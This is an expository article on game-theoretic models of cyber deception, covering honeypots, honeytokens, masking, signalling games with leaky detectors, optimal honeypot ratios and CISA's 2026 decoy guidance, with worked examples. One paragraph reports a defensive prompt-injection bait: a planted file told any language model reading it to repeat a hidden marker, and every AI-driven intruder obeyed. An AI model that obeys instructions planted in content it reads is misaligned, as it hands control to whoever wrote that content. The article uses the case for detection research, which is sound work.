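# Game-theoretic models of cyber deception, and how attacker persistence and intelligence bear on a defence

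## What cyber deception is and how a game describes it

Cyber deception is the use of false information to protect a computer network. A defender sets up machines that do no real work, plants passwords that open nothing, or disguises real systems. An intruder who believes the false information wastes effort, reveals their presence or attacks the wrong target. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes the idea common to these methods as manipulating an attacker's beliefs so that the attacker makes worse decisions.

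Cyber deception acts on what attackers know, and it can still work after they get past the firewalls and access controls meant mainly to keep them out. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) argue for it in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* on the grounds that intruders often gain inside access unnoticed and learn the network by reconnaissance, while defenders understand little about the threats they face. They define deceiving as giving someone a false belief on purpose or keeping someone from a true one, and both are possible in a network.

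### One intrusion, from scan to theft

Suppose an intruder has tricked an employee of a small water utility into giving up a password and taken control of one office computer. The intruder wants the customer records but does not know where they are, so they scan the network. Their software sends a short message to every address and notes which machines answer and what operating system and services each appears to run.

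A decoy is any false asset, whether a machine, account, file or credential, that a defender places to mislead or reveal an attacker. A honeypot is a decoy machine or service that the defender watches and that has no legitimate users. To make a honeypot convincing, defenders add documents, accounts and browser history that make it look as if people work there. MITRE (2021), a US nonprofit that does security research for the government, calls this material "pocket litter".

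The defender can also use masking, which makes a real machine give false answers to scans. The records server, for example, might answer as if it were configured as a print server. Zhu and colleagues describe a model by Sushil Jajodia and co-workers in which the defender returns a mix of true and false scan results and judges success by the resulting distribution of the attacker's beliefs about the system. Thomas Carroll and Daniel Grosu modelled a defender who can disguise honeypots as real systems and real systems as honeypots. The second disguise is useful if the attacker avoids anything that resembles a trap.

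The intruder next searches the office computer for saved passwords and finds two administrator accounts. One is real, and the other is a decoy that the defender planted and nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, explains the value of such a decoy with a hypothetical example (FDD, 2021). An alert about odd activity on Smith's account may be one of dozens that day, and someone must first decide whether to investigate it. Jones does not exist, so any activity on the Jones account indicates a breach, and the defenders can respond at once.

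Finally, the intruder reaches a shared folder and starts copying files. A decoy file among the real ones can still raise an alarm, though a late one.

A decoy can serve as an alarm or a diversion. An intruder has to touch it only once to set off the alarm, even if they recognise the decoy a second later, but it diverts them only while they believe it is real. Its use as an alarm is better established. Dickinson's *Implementer's Guide to Deception Technologies* (2020), a paper sponsored by three security vendors, calls threat detection both the primary purpose of deception and its most mature benefit. Poor design can make a decoy fail in either role. According to ITPro's *How to use cyber-deception in your security strategy*, attackers can recognise badly designed decoys by their technical fingerprints and avoid them, using tools that automate the check.

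### Current official advice

On 16 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* that the 22-page document is the agency's first guidance on deploying decoys. CISA wrote the guidance mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, especially those with limited staff or money.

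CISA assumes that intruders will eventually get some access. It is particularly concerned about intruders who log in with valid stolen credentials and then use the network's own administrative tools, a practice known as living off the land. Conventional monitoring has trouble distinguishing these intruders from employees. Decoys suit this problem well because employees have no reason to use them. The agency presents decoys as an addition to "zero trust", the principle that no user, device or network segment should be trusted by default. *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026) lists the benefits CISA expects, including faster detection and a better idea of where to focus defensive effort.

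CISA's guidance concerns decoys inside the organisation's own network, and it favours honeytokens over honeypots. A honeytoken is a decoy data item, such as a fake record, file or credential. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*, notes that CISA rates honeytokens low in complexity and honeypots medium to high. Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*, describes breadcrumbs as hints, such as a saved connection or a line in a configuration file, that steer an attacker towards a decoy. A tripwire is any of these decoys or hints once the defender has set it to raise an alarm. Examples include fake administrator credentials, decoy folders on executives' desktops and a bogus spreadsheet on a monitored share. CISA wants each tripwire to reflect a known threat, stand apart from normal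 behaviour, be detectable with existing monitoring and have a response procedure. It also warns that attackers must not be able to use a decoy to reach real systems.

CISA borrows three goals from Engage, MITRE's framework for planning operations against intruders. The goals are to expose intruders, to affect them by disrupting their work or making it harder, and to elicit information by watching them in a controlled environment. CISA's practical material covers exposure. Elicitation needs isolated infrastructure and skilled staff, and CISA treats it as a later step.

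In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (November 2026), Zeltser, a long-standing supporter of cyber deception, writes that he has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require it.

CISA's central claim about honeytokens is that "[a]ny interaction strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity." The claim does not cover how often an intruder will trigger an alert, which depends on how the intruder behaves.

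### Six kinds of defensive deception

Honeypots and planted credentials are only part of the field. Pawlick and colleagues reviewed 24 articles that apply game theory to defensive deception and sorted them into six kinds:

- Perturbation adds noise to sensitive data to limit what leaks.
- Moving target defence keeps changing or randomising the network so that reconnaissance is worth less.
- Obfuscation hides valuable things among worthless ones, for example real traffic among decoy traffic.
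- Mixing passes messages or identities through an exchange so that nobody can link sender to receiver.
- Honey-x, named for honeypots, honeynets and honeytokens, draws attackers to false assets that look valuable.
- Attacker engagement influences an intruder over many interactions, to waste its resources and learn about it.

The first four hide something true, while the last two, honey-x and attacker engagement, create a specific false belief. These two differ in duration, with honey-x modelled as one interaction and attacker engagement as several. Most of the models the survey covers have only one interaction.

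Masking is hard to classify in this scheme. A server that gives false answers about itself hides a truth by altering its own data, which strictly fits the definition of perturbation, a label the survey otherwise applies to privacy. Yet Pawlick and colleagues classify Carroll and Grosu's two-way disguise as honey-x. They also use "decoy" more narrowly than CISA does, for false items meant to conceal real ones. They treat honeypots separately because honeypots are meant to attract attention.

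### The parts of a game

The success of any of these deceptions depends on how the attacker responds, and that response depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, which it describes as games with five parts.

The game usually has two players, a defender and an attacker, each with a set of actions. The defender's actions might be all the ways to place three honeypots among forty addresses, and the attacker's might be the machines it could attack, plus the option of leaving. Payoffs are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. If the defender does d and the attacker does a, the defender receives U_D(d, a) and the attacker receives U_A(d, a). Information is what each player knows when it chooses. The order of moves determines who acts first and whether the other player sees that action. A player's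 strategy is its plan for playing the game. When a defender acts repeatedly, its strategy is usually called a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do in each situation it can observe.

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so that U_A = −U_D. This suits a fight over a single asset, but it suits deception less well once costs are included, because what the defender spends on a honeypot is not a gain for the attacker, and a week that the attacker wastes may be worth little to the defender. The assumption is still useful because a defender who plans as if the attacker wanted to cause the most harm can limit its losses regardless of the attacker's real goals, as long as the model includes the actions the attacker can take.

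Players may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. For example, a defender might put the honeypot in the finance department with probability 0.6 and in engineering with probability 0.4. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff it can get against the other player's strategy. An equilibrium, often called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies that are all best responses to each other, so no player gains by changing only its own.

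That definition suits players who choose without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds to it. To solve the game, the modeller works backwards, finding the attacker's best response BR(d) to each defender strategy d and then choosing the d that maximises U_D(d, BR(d)). If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the modeller needs a rule for ties, and a common one assumes the attacker picks the response the defender prefers. Security researchers like this form because a patient attacker can watch a defence before attacking.

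A minimax strategy minimises the defender's worst possible loss over all modelled attacker responses. If L(d, a) is the defender's loss when it plays d and the attacker plays a, a minimax strategy is a d that minimises the maximum of L(d, a) over a. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the lowest loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest gain the attacker can guarantee, provided both may randomise. The defender's minimax strategies are then exactly its equilibrium strategies, and committing to one first does not increase the loss it can guarantee.

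### Two machines, one attempt

In the smallest example, a defender hides one asset on machine A or machine B, and an attacker may try one machine. The attacker gets 1 if it finds the asset and 0 if not, and the defender loses the same amount. The table gives the attacker's payoff.

| | Attacker tries A | Attacker tries B |
|---|---|---|
| Asset on A | 1 | 0 |
| Asset on B | 0 | 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always puts the asset on A, the attacker goes to A. The defender then prefers B, the attacker follows, and so on.

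Now suppose the defender uses A with probability p and the attacker tries A with probability q. The attacker succeeds with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If p = 0.7, an attacker who knows this always tries A and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. In general, an attacker who knows p can succeed with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The defender minimises this by setting p = 1/2, and the attacker then succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever q is. Likewise, an attacker who sets q = 1/2 succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever p is. The only equilibrium is therefore p = q = 1/2, because if either side favours one option, the other can exploit it.

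The defender can reveal that it tosses a fair coin for each placement without raising the attacker's chance of success above one half. The defender must keep the result of each toss secret. If the attacker learns the result, it always succeeds. If it has only partial information, such as a scan that identifies the right machine 80 per cent of the time, it can follow the scan and succeed 80 per cent of the time.

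Larger models also let the attacker know the general plan of the defence but not the specific placements. In work by Sailik Sengupta and co-workers that Pawlick and colleagues review, a defender randomly places a limited number of intrusion detectors in a cloud network. The attacker knows the placement probabilities before picking a target, but not where the detectors are. In a model by Karel Durkota and co-workers, the attacker knows how many honeypots the network contains, but not which machines they are.

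### Attacker intelligence and attacker persistence

The answer of one half depends on two assumptions about the attacker, and changing either one changes the answer. Anyone who evaluates a deceptive defence makes both assumptions, even if they don't state them.

Attacker intelligence is how much the attacker knows about the deception and how well it reasons from what it sees, including how it revises its beliefs after a suspicious clue. A naive attacker, at the low end, takes what it observes at face value. A fully informed attacker, at the high end of knowledge, knows the defender's deception scheme exactly, but not the outcome of any random choice the defender keeps secret.

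A simple example with two machines shows how much the attacker's knowledge of the defender's strategy matters. Suppose the defender flips a fair coin to decide which machine holds the asset, then always labels the empty machine "customer records" and the other one "printer". A naive attacker believes the labels and always chooses the empty machine. A fully informed attacker knows how the defender assigns the labels, so always finds the asset. If the defender instead assigns the labels by a second fair coin flip, both attackers succeed half the time. Against a mixture of the two types, always lying is therefore better than labelling at random only if fewer than half of the attackers are fully informed.

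Attacker persistence is how many attempts the attacker will make, and how much time and resources it will spend, before it stops, though researchers also use the word in other senses. The two-machine game allows one attempt. If the attacker gets a second, it is certain to find the asset, even if the coin is fair, because a failed first attempt reveals that the asset is on the other machine. The defender can restore the one-attempt limit by making the empty machine a honeypot and removing the attacker when it touches that machine, but the limit holds only until the attacker returns.

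Persistence can work against an attacker when the defence uses tripwires. Suppose a network has ten administrator credentials, two of them planted to raise an alarm when used. An intruder who cannot tell them apart and tries them in random order has a 20 per cent chance of setting off an alarm in one attempt, 53 per cent in three and 78 per cent in five. An intruder who can recognise the planted ones sets off no alarm. The defence's estimated strength therefore depends on whether the attacker is assumed to recognise the planted credentials and, if not, on how many attempts the attacker is assumed to make.

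Persistence and intelligence need not go together. A crude script may naively keep trying every way in for months, while a skilled criminal may suspect a trap and leave after an hour. Fast attackers are not necessarily perceptive either. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Mascellino that her team had planted a file in a vulnerable system. The file contained an instruction for any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven operator the team tracked obeyed, but one human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and avoided it.

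Practical advice makes the same assumptions, usually without stating them. In SC Media UK's *CISA Wants CNI Firms To Use Cyber Decoys*, Andy Smith of the decoy company Tracebit argues that attackers who know decoys may be present must question whether each credential will help them or expose them. This assumes that they are intelligent enough to have such doubts. Smith also expects dead ends and rising costs to persuade attackers to move on to another target, which assumes that their persistence is limited. In the same article, Stefan Liversidge of the security firm OPSWAT describes the state-sponsored groups that threaten critical infrastructure as intent on gaining and keeping access. Delay would probably discourage such a group much less than it would a thief looking for an easy target.

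## Decoys as signals that an attacker may doubt

An intruder who knows that some machines on a network may be honeypots has to decide how far to trust each machine's appearance. The standard model of this decision is a signalling game, in which a sender knows a fact and chooses what to show, and a receiver sees only what the sender shows and then acts. Carroll and Grosu's model of two-way disguise, from *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (2011), is a signalling game, and several later models modify it.

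### How the game is played

The game deals with one machine at a time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, give the usual order of moves, which for honeypots works like this:

1. Chance makes the machine a honeypot with probability h and a real machine with probability 1 − h. Both players know h, the share of honeypots in the network.
2. The defender, who knows which kind of machine it is, chooses whether it looks real or looks like a honeypot.
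3. The attacker sees the look and revises its belief about the kind.
4. The attacker attacks or withdraws, and both players receive their payoffs.

Signs such as default settings and services that support only part of a protocol can give a honeypot away. A defender can remove these signs from honeypots or add them to real machines. *WiP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper on layered deception, recommends adding them to real machines against sophisticated groups in particular, because these groups are especially unlikely to touch a system they suspect. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) reports a human experiment in which disguised honeypots drew more attacks than honeypots with default settings, but disguising the real machines as well made no significant difference.

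Bayes' rule turns the attacker's starting belief into its revised one. Suppose the defender makes a honeypot look real with probability r and a real machine look real with probability s. An attacker who sees a real-looking machine should then believe it is a honeypot with probability

hr / (hr + (1 − h)s).

An attacker faces 100 machines, 20 of which are honeypots. If all 80 real machines and 10 of the honeypots look real, the attacker's belief that a real-looking machine is a honeypot falls from 20 to 11 per cent (10 in 90). If all 20 honeypots look real, the belief stays at 20 per cent, because a machine's appearance then carries no information.

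A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player, plus beliefs for the attacker, that meet three conditions. First, for each kind of machine, the defender chooses the best look given how the attacker responds. Second, for each look, the attacker chooses the best action given its belief. Third, the attacker's beliefs follow from the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule. If the defender never uses a look, the formula would divide by zero, so the definition allows any belief about that look.

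The condition on beliefs assumes a fully informed attacker, since nobody can apply the formula without knowing h, r and s.

Game theorists classify these equilibria by how much a machine's appearance reveals. In a separating equilibrium, real machines and honeypots always look different, so the attacker can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, the defender chooses appearances in the same way for both kinds, so the attacker learns nothing from them. In a partially separating equilibrium, a machine's appearance changes the attacker's belief about which kind it is but leaves some doubt.

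### Why separation fails

Suppose every real machine looks real and every honeypot looks like a honeypot. The attacker then attacks every real machine and no honeypots. This is not an equilibrium, because the defender would do better to make a real machine look like a honeypot, so that the attacker leaves it alone. Making every real machine look like a honeypot and every honeypot look real fails too, just as always lying on the labels failed against a fully informed attacker.

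The argument assumes that the defender always wants the attacker to guess wrong and that the disguise costs nothing. Game theorists call a signal with no cost "cheap talk". According to the 2017 survey by Pawlick et al., Carroll and Grosu's game has no separating equilibrium, but it has hybrid equilibria in which the defender gains by partly revealing the truth. The survey also describes a model of denial-of-service attacks by Çeker et al. in which each disguise has a cost. Separating equilibria then appear for some parameter values. A rational attacker can work out that a disguise is not worth applying if it costs more than it saves.

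Zhang and colleagues study deception in which the hidden fact is a value on a scale and lying carries a penalty. The sender wants the receiver to guess too high, but the penalty grows as its report gets further from the truth. On some stretches of the scale, which the chapter calls undeceivable, each true value produces a different report, so the receiver can work out the exact value even though the sender exaggerates. On each deceivable stretch, all values produce the same report, so the receiver knows only which stretch the value is in unless it investigates.

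### An illustration: when does the attacker withdraw?

The numbers in this example are invented. An attack gains the attacker 4 on a real machine and costs it 6 on a honeypot, and withdrawing is worth 0. The defender makes every machine look real, so the attacker's belief stays at h. An attack is then worth

4(1 − h) − 6h = 4 − 10h

on average. This is positive below h = 0.4 and negative above it. With 39 per cent honeypots the attacker attacks everything, and with 41 per cent it attacks nothing.

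A defender with only 30 honeypots and 70 real machines could do better by choosing looks cleverly if it could commit to a plan in advance. It would give the honeypot look to all 30 honeypots and 44 of the real machines. Honeypots would then make up 40.5 per cent of those 74 machines, so the attacker would leave them alone and attack only the other 26. But in a signalling game the defender cannot commit to this plan. Each of the 26 exposed machines would be safer with the honeypot look, and if the defender gives it to all of them, the attacker's belief that any given machine is a honeypot returns to 30 per cent and the attacker attacks everything.

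In Bayesian persuasion models, the defender can commit to a signalling rule. *STARDIS* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection for satellites, uses such a model and says that commitment is what distinguishes it from cheap talk. Commitment helps only if the attacker has some reason to believe that the defender will stick to its rule, so choosing between the two models means making an assumption about the attacker as well as the defender.

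If the share of honeypots rises to 50 per cent, an attacker without a detector would withdraw. Suppose the attacker has one that flags 70 per cent of honeypots posing as real machines and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real ones. For every 100 machines, the attacker would see the following.

| Detector result | Honeypots | Real machines | Belief that it is a honeypot | Average value of attacking | Best action |
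|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 15 | 45 | 25% | 1.5 | Attack |
| Alarm | 35 | 5 | 87.5% | −4.75 | Withdraw |

Although the detector misses nearly a third of the honeypots, an attacker using it hits 45 of the 50 real machines, compared with none without it. To deter the attacker completely by the same method, the defender would need honeypots to make up two thirds of the network instead of 40 per cent.

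### Deception that leaks evidence

Attackers do test for honeypots. In Carroll and Grosu's game, the attacker can give up some payoff to test a system before attacking, and the survey by Pawlick et al. describes a game by Kiekintveld and co-workers in which probes have some probability of returning a wrong answer. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) describes a test based on timing. Honeypots often run on virtual machines, where certain processor instructions take longer than on physical hardware. An attacker can time a loop of these instructions and suspect any machine slower than some cut-off. Timings vary, so any cut-off will miss some virtual machines and flag some physical ones. A lower cut-off catches more honeypots but also produces more false alarms.

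Pawlick and Zhu added such a detector to the signalling game, and Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) worked out the game's equilibria in full in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. The detector raises an alarm with probability β when a machine's appearance is false and with probability α when it is true. The attacker updates its belief twice, first on the appearance and then on whether there is an alarm. Both players know α and β, so the defender can anticipate how often its lies will trigger an alarm, though it cannot control the alarm on any given machine.

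There is still no separating equilibrium, and pooling now also fails over a middle range of honeypot shares, which includes the 50 per cent in the illustration. If every machine looks real, the attacker hits 90 per cent of the real ones. Suppose the defender disguises a real machine as a honeypot, and the attacker again trusts the look unless the alarm sounds. The alarm exposes the disguise 70 per cent of the time, so the machine's risk of attack falls from 90 to 70 per cent, and the defender gains by changing. Pawlick and colleagues prove that no other response to the unused look would make pooling stable, except when the detector's two error rates are equal.

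In the equilibrium that replaces it, both sides randomise. Under their method, the defender in the illustration makes about 56 per cent of real machines look like honeypots and leaves only 12.5 per cent of honeypots looking like honeypots. The attacker attacks 75 per cent of real machines and 25 per cent of honeypots. Its average payoff per machine is 0.75, compared with 0.9 when the defender made everything look real. By adapting, the defender recovers some of what it lost because of the detector, but only a small part.

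Pawlick and colleagues apply the model to a network where the attacker sees how active each machine is. Real machines are normally busy and honeypots quiet, but a defender can simulate traffic and mouse movements on a honeypot or suppress activity on a real server. Their detector catches 90 per cent of machines disguised in this way and gives false alarms on 30 per cent of undisguised ones. The equilibrium depends on which of five ranges the share of honeypots falls in.

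| Share of honeypots | What the defender shows | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All machines busy, or all quiet | Attacks everything |
| 9–19% | All machines busy | Attacks everything, even after an alarm |
| 19–67% | A random mixture for each kind | Uses both the look and the alarm |
| 67–83% | All machines quiet | Withdraws from everything |
| Above 83% | All machines busy, or all quiet | Withdraws from everything |

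At a share of 28 per cent, for instance, the defender leaves about 47 per cent of honeypots quiet and makes about 9 per cent of real machines look quiet. The attacker trusts a machine's appearance if there is no alarm. After an alarm, it usually does the opposite of what the appearance suggests, but it still trusts the appearance about one time in six.

The kind of error a detector makes also affects how honest the defender is. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if it catches many lies but raises many false alarms, and conservative if it raises few false alarms but misses many lies. They prove that if the attacker's stakes are equal for both kinds of machine, then wherever the equilibrium is unique, the defender shows the truth at least half the time when the detector is aggressive and at most half the time when it is conservative. Their numerical experiments suggest that,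 for a given overall detector quality, the attacker does best when the two error rates are equal, but they leave the proof to later work.

### When the defender gains from being doubted

Pawlick and Zhu found that a deceiver sometimes does better when its victim has a more accurate lie detector. In their example, with payoffs adapted from Carroll and Grosu, the attacker gains 15 from a real machine and loses 22 on a honeypot. The defender loses 10 when the attacker compromises a real machine, gains 1 when a real machine escapes attack, and gains 5 from watching an attack on a honeypot. Without a detector, the attacker withdraws once honeypots exceed about 40 per cent of machines. They then gave the attacker a poor detector, which catches 80 per cent of lies and gives false alarms on half of truthful machines.

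The table compares two networks, using these payoffs and the equilibrium formulas from the 2018 paper.

| Share of honeypots | Attacker's detector | Real machines attacked | Honeypots attacked | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | None | 100% | 100% | −4.75 |
| 35% | Poor | 62% | 38% | −3.08 |
| 50% | None | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | Poor | 62% | 38% | −1.92 |

When honeypots make up 50 per cent of the network, the result is intuitive. The attacker would have stayed away without the detector, which gives it the confidence to attack. At 35 per cent, the attacker would have attacked everything without the detector, because honeypots were too few to deter it. With the detector, it sometimes holds back when it suspects a honeypot, and some of the machines it spares are real. The defender sees fewer attacks on its honeypots, but it values those much less than the real machines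 it saves. Pawlick and Zhu report that the defender gains when honeypots make up roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the network, a range in which the attacker also gains.

For the defender to gain, the share of honeypots has to be too low to deter the attacker unaided, but high enough for the attacker to heed an alarm. The detector also has to make mistakes. With a perfect one, the attacker would hit every real machine and no honeypots, leaving the defender worse off than if it had attacked everything. Finally, real machines must matter enough. Let L be the difference it makes to the defender whether the attacker hits or spares a real machine, and V the corresponding difference for a honeypot. For an aggressive detector, the formulas imply that the defender gains in the middle region, compared with an attacker that attacks everything, if

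(1 − h)αL > hβV.

In the example with 35 per cent honeypots, L is 11 and V is 5, so the left side is about 3.6 and the right side 1.4.

The same reasoning explains a puzzling pair of results in the 2018 paper, in which Pawlick and colleagues compared three detectors of different quality. When 10 per cent of the machines were honeypots, the defender did best against the most accurate detector, but at 40 per cent it did best against the least accurate. At 10 per cent, only a very good detector makes the attacker hold back. At 40 per cent even a weak one does, and further accuracy only helps the attacker find the real machines.

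Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate leaks, since signs of deception can sometimes deter attackers. This advice is sound only for a defender who is short of honeypots. In the 2015 example, raising the share of honeypots from 35 to 41 per cent would improve the defender's payoff against an attacker with no detector from −4.75 to about 0.6, which is far better than the defender would do by leaking evidence. The result also requires an attacker who weighs the evidence properly. Attackers differ in this, and *Rouxii* (2026) found that how much honeypots mislead AI attackers depends sharply on whether the attackers' prompts prepare them for deception.

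### How many honeypots to run

Most of these models treat the share of honeypots as fixed and assume that honeypots cost nothing to run. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, let the defender choose the share and give each honeypot a running cost. They also drop the assumption that a defender can disguise real machines at will. A control server in a power plant is as busy as its work requires, so in their model a fixed fraction γ of real machines looks busy and the rest look quiet. The defender can choose how only the honeypots look, and making one look busy costs extra.

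The equilibrium changes form at two thresholds, which are easiest to state as the number of honeypots per real machine:

- first threshold: Aγ
- second threshold: Aγ + B(1 − γ)

A is the attacker's net gain from hitting a busy real machine divided by its loss from hitting a busy honeypot, and B is the same ratio for quiet machines. In the paper's numerical example, A is 30/110 and B is 10/20. With these values, a network with 100 real machines, half of them busy, reaches the first threshold at about 14 honeypots and the second at about 39.

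With fewer than 14 honeypots, all of them look busy and the attacker attacks every machine. Between 14 and 39, it attacks every quiet machine and 90 per cent of busy ones. Above 39, it leaves quiet machines alone but still attacks 80 per cent of busy ones. The 80 per cent follows from the payoffs in the example, where making a honeypot look busy takes 80 from the defender's payoff and an attack on a busy honeypot adds 100. The defender will make honeypots look busy only if the attacker attacks busy machines often enough to offset that loss, and if no honeypots looked busy, the attacker would attack every busy machine.

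Xu and colleagues prove that the best number of honeypots is always at one of the two thresholds, or just above or below it. When half the real machines are busy, the best number is just above the second threshold, where honeypots make up about 28 per cent of the network. The defender's average payoff per real machine is then −17.9, compared with −30 without honeypots. When 85 per cent of real machines are busy, the best number is just below the first threshold, at about 19 per cent of the network, and the payoff improves less, from −37 to −33.5. The best choice switches from one threshold to the other when about 79 per cent of real machines are busy.

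Above the second threshold, the defender uses honeypots to deter attacks. On average the defender loses the running cost of each one, but together they make quiet machines too risky to attack. When few real machines are quiet, deterrence protects little, and the defender does better with a smaller number of busy honeypots. The attacker hits these every time, and the information the defender gains from each is worth more than its running cost.

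An optimum at a threshold is fragile, however. In the example with half the machines busy, a defender who stops just short of the second threshold gets −26.1 instead of −17.9. Pawlick and Zhu had noticed the same sharp drop in their own model. They add that at the threshold an attacker loses almost nothing by attacking when it should withdraw, while the defender loses a great deal. A malicious attacker might therefore attack anyway to do the damage. When the aim is deterrence, a cautious defender would run more honeypots than the calculated minimum, despite the added expense.

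### Whether players find the equilibrium

Play would be stable at an equilibrium, but that is no reason to think that real opponents would reach one. Xu and colleagues test whether players do by using fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes that the other's past frequencies will continue and chooses its best response. In their version, whether a machine is real or a honeypot is redrawn at random every round. The attacker can infer how often honeypots look busy without discovering what each machine was. It counts how often machines look busy and subtracts the part that real machines account for.

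They prove that play converges to the equilibrium that is best for the defender if the defender sets the share slightly off the threshold and γ does not equal one particular value. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the players' strategies settled after roughly 10,000 rounds and the average payoff after about 20,000.

This result supports the equilibrium but is weaker evidence about real intrusions. The simulated attacker knows the share of honeypots and γ from the start, and the network stays the same throughout. Few intruders will get 10,000 tries at an unchanging network, particularly if the defenders remove them after they touch a honeypot. The result applies better to automated attacks on many similar networks than to one intruder in one network. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) instead treats belief, scepticism and experience with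 deceptive devices as separate influences on an attacker's decisions.

### Where the payoffs come from

Every threshold in these models depends on what the attacker gains and loses, which the defender has to guess. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) objects that signalling models use abstract constants as payoffs, with no link to standard vulnerability scores or estimates of financial loss, and that they update beliefs from fixed probabilities instead of live security logs. The first objection applies to much of this work, including Pawlick and Zhu's example, which took its numbers from an earlier model. Çeker and co-workers are a partial exception, since they propose a way to derive payoffs from existing security evaluations.

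Better vulnerability scores would improve estimates of the defender's losses more than estimates of the attacker's. An intruder's loss from attacking a honeypot depends on how much they mind exposure, which a vulnerability score doesn't measure. In the illustration with payoffs of 4 and 6, a defender who runs 41 per cent honeypots deters the attacker completely. If the attacker really loses only 5 to a honeypot, the threshold is 44 per cent, and the same network does not deter them at all.

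## How much the attacker knows about the deception

The attacker in a signalling game can apply Bayes' rule only because it knows how often the defender lies. A real intruder may know far less, though a malicious insider might know as much. Two papers give the defender's best deception against attackers with different levels of knowledge. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) studies masking in a computer network. *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?* (Nguyen and Xu, 2022) studies patrols that guard physical targets, with wildlife reserves as a main example. Against the most capable attacker, masking still gives the defender some protection in the network game, but in the patrol game a defender who is able to deceive can end up worse off than an honest one.

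### The Cyber Deception Game

In Schlenker and colleagues' Cyber Deception Game, every machine has a true configuration (its operating system, services and other attributes) and an observed configuration (what a scan returns). The game is zero-sum, and a machine's value to the attacker depends only on its true configuration. That value can be negative if an attack would probably fail or would yield fake data.

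The defender moves first and decides how many machines of each true configuration will show each observed configuration. Some masks are technically impossible, and every mask has a cost that counts against a fixed budget. The defender must also keep to one arrangement. Schlenker and colleagues rule out randomising because administrators seldom change their networks, so attackers see a static picture.

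Machines that show the same observed configuration look identical to the attacker. It can only choose an observed configuration and attack one of the machines behind it at random. Let φ(f, g) be the number of machines with true configuration f that show g, let N(g) be the total number that show g, and let U(f) be the value of a machine with true configuration f. The attacker's expected gain from choosing g is

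Σ φ(f, g) U(f) / N(g), summed over all f.

This is just the average true value of the machines that show g.

The fully informed attacker, which the paper calls "powerful", knows the values, the possible masks and φ. It can calculate each of these averages and choose the highest, but it cannot tell apart two machines that look the same. Schlenker and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn this much through insiders or leaks. The naive attacker has a fixed ranking of observed configurations, perhaps taken from a public vulnerability database, and attacks the highest-ranked one it sees. The defender knows this ranking.

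### Three machines and two looks

Schlenker and colleagues illustrate the model with a network of three machines, A, B and C, worth 10, 0 and 6 to the attacker. Each machine has one of two observed configurations, which show its operating system as either L or W. Machine A can show only L, and machine C can show only W. Machine B can show either, and masking costs nothing, so the defender only has to decide which one B shows.

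| B shows | Average value behind L | Average value behind W | Fully informed attacker gains | Naive attacker who prefers L gains | Naive attacker who prefers W gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 (A and B) | 6 (C) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| W | 10 (A) | 3 (B and C) | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Without masking, an attacker would see all three true configurations and choose A, gaining 10. Grouping B with A limits a fully informed attacker to 6, because the attacker can't tell A from B and would have only an even chance of hitting A, which makes C the better choice. Grouping B with C leaves A exposed, and the informed attacker gains 10, the same as with no deception.

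Against a naive attacker who prefers W, the defender does better to do the reverse and put B behind W, so that half of the attacks hit a worthless machine and the average loss is only 3. That plan relies on the attacker never looking at L. The defender loses 10 if the attacker is fully informed, or if the attacker is naive but the defender has misjudged its preference.

Suppose a share q of attackers are fully informed and the rest are naive attackers who prefer W. If the defender groups B with A, it loses 6 to either type. If it groups B with C, it loses 3(1 − q) + 10q, or 3 + 7q, on average. Grouping B with C therefore gives the lower average loss only if q is below 3/7, about 43 per cent.

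An attacker that knows what the three machines are and which masks are possible can become fully informed about this network without a leak, by counting the machines that show L. If two machines show L, B is one of them, and if only one does, B shows W. The defender would therefore gain nothing here by choosing B's look at random. Randomising can be useful in larger networks, and *Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games* (2021) presents a zero-sum masking game in which the defender randomises which attributes to hide.

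### Masking cannot beat the average

The three machines are worth 16 in total, an average of 5.33 each. Schlenker and colleagues prove that no arrangement of masks can keep a fully informed attacker's expected gain below this average.

The proof uses the fact that masks sort the machines into groups whose members look alike. Suppose there are K machines with average value m, so their total value is Km. If every group had an average below m, the total would be less than Km, which is impossible. So at least one group has an average of m or more. A fully informed attacker knows which group that is and attacks it.

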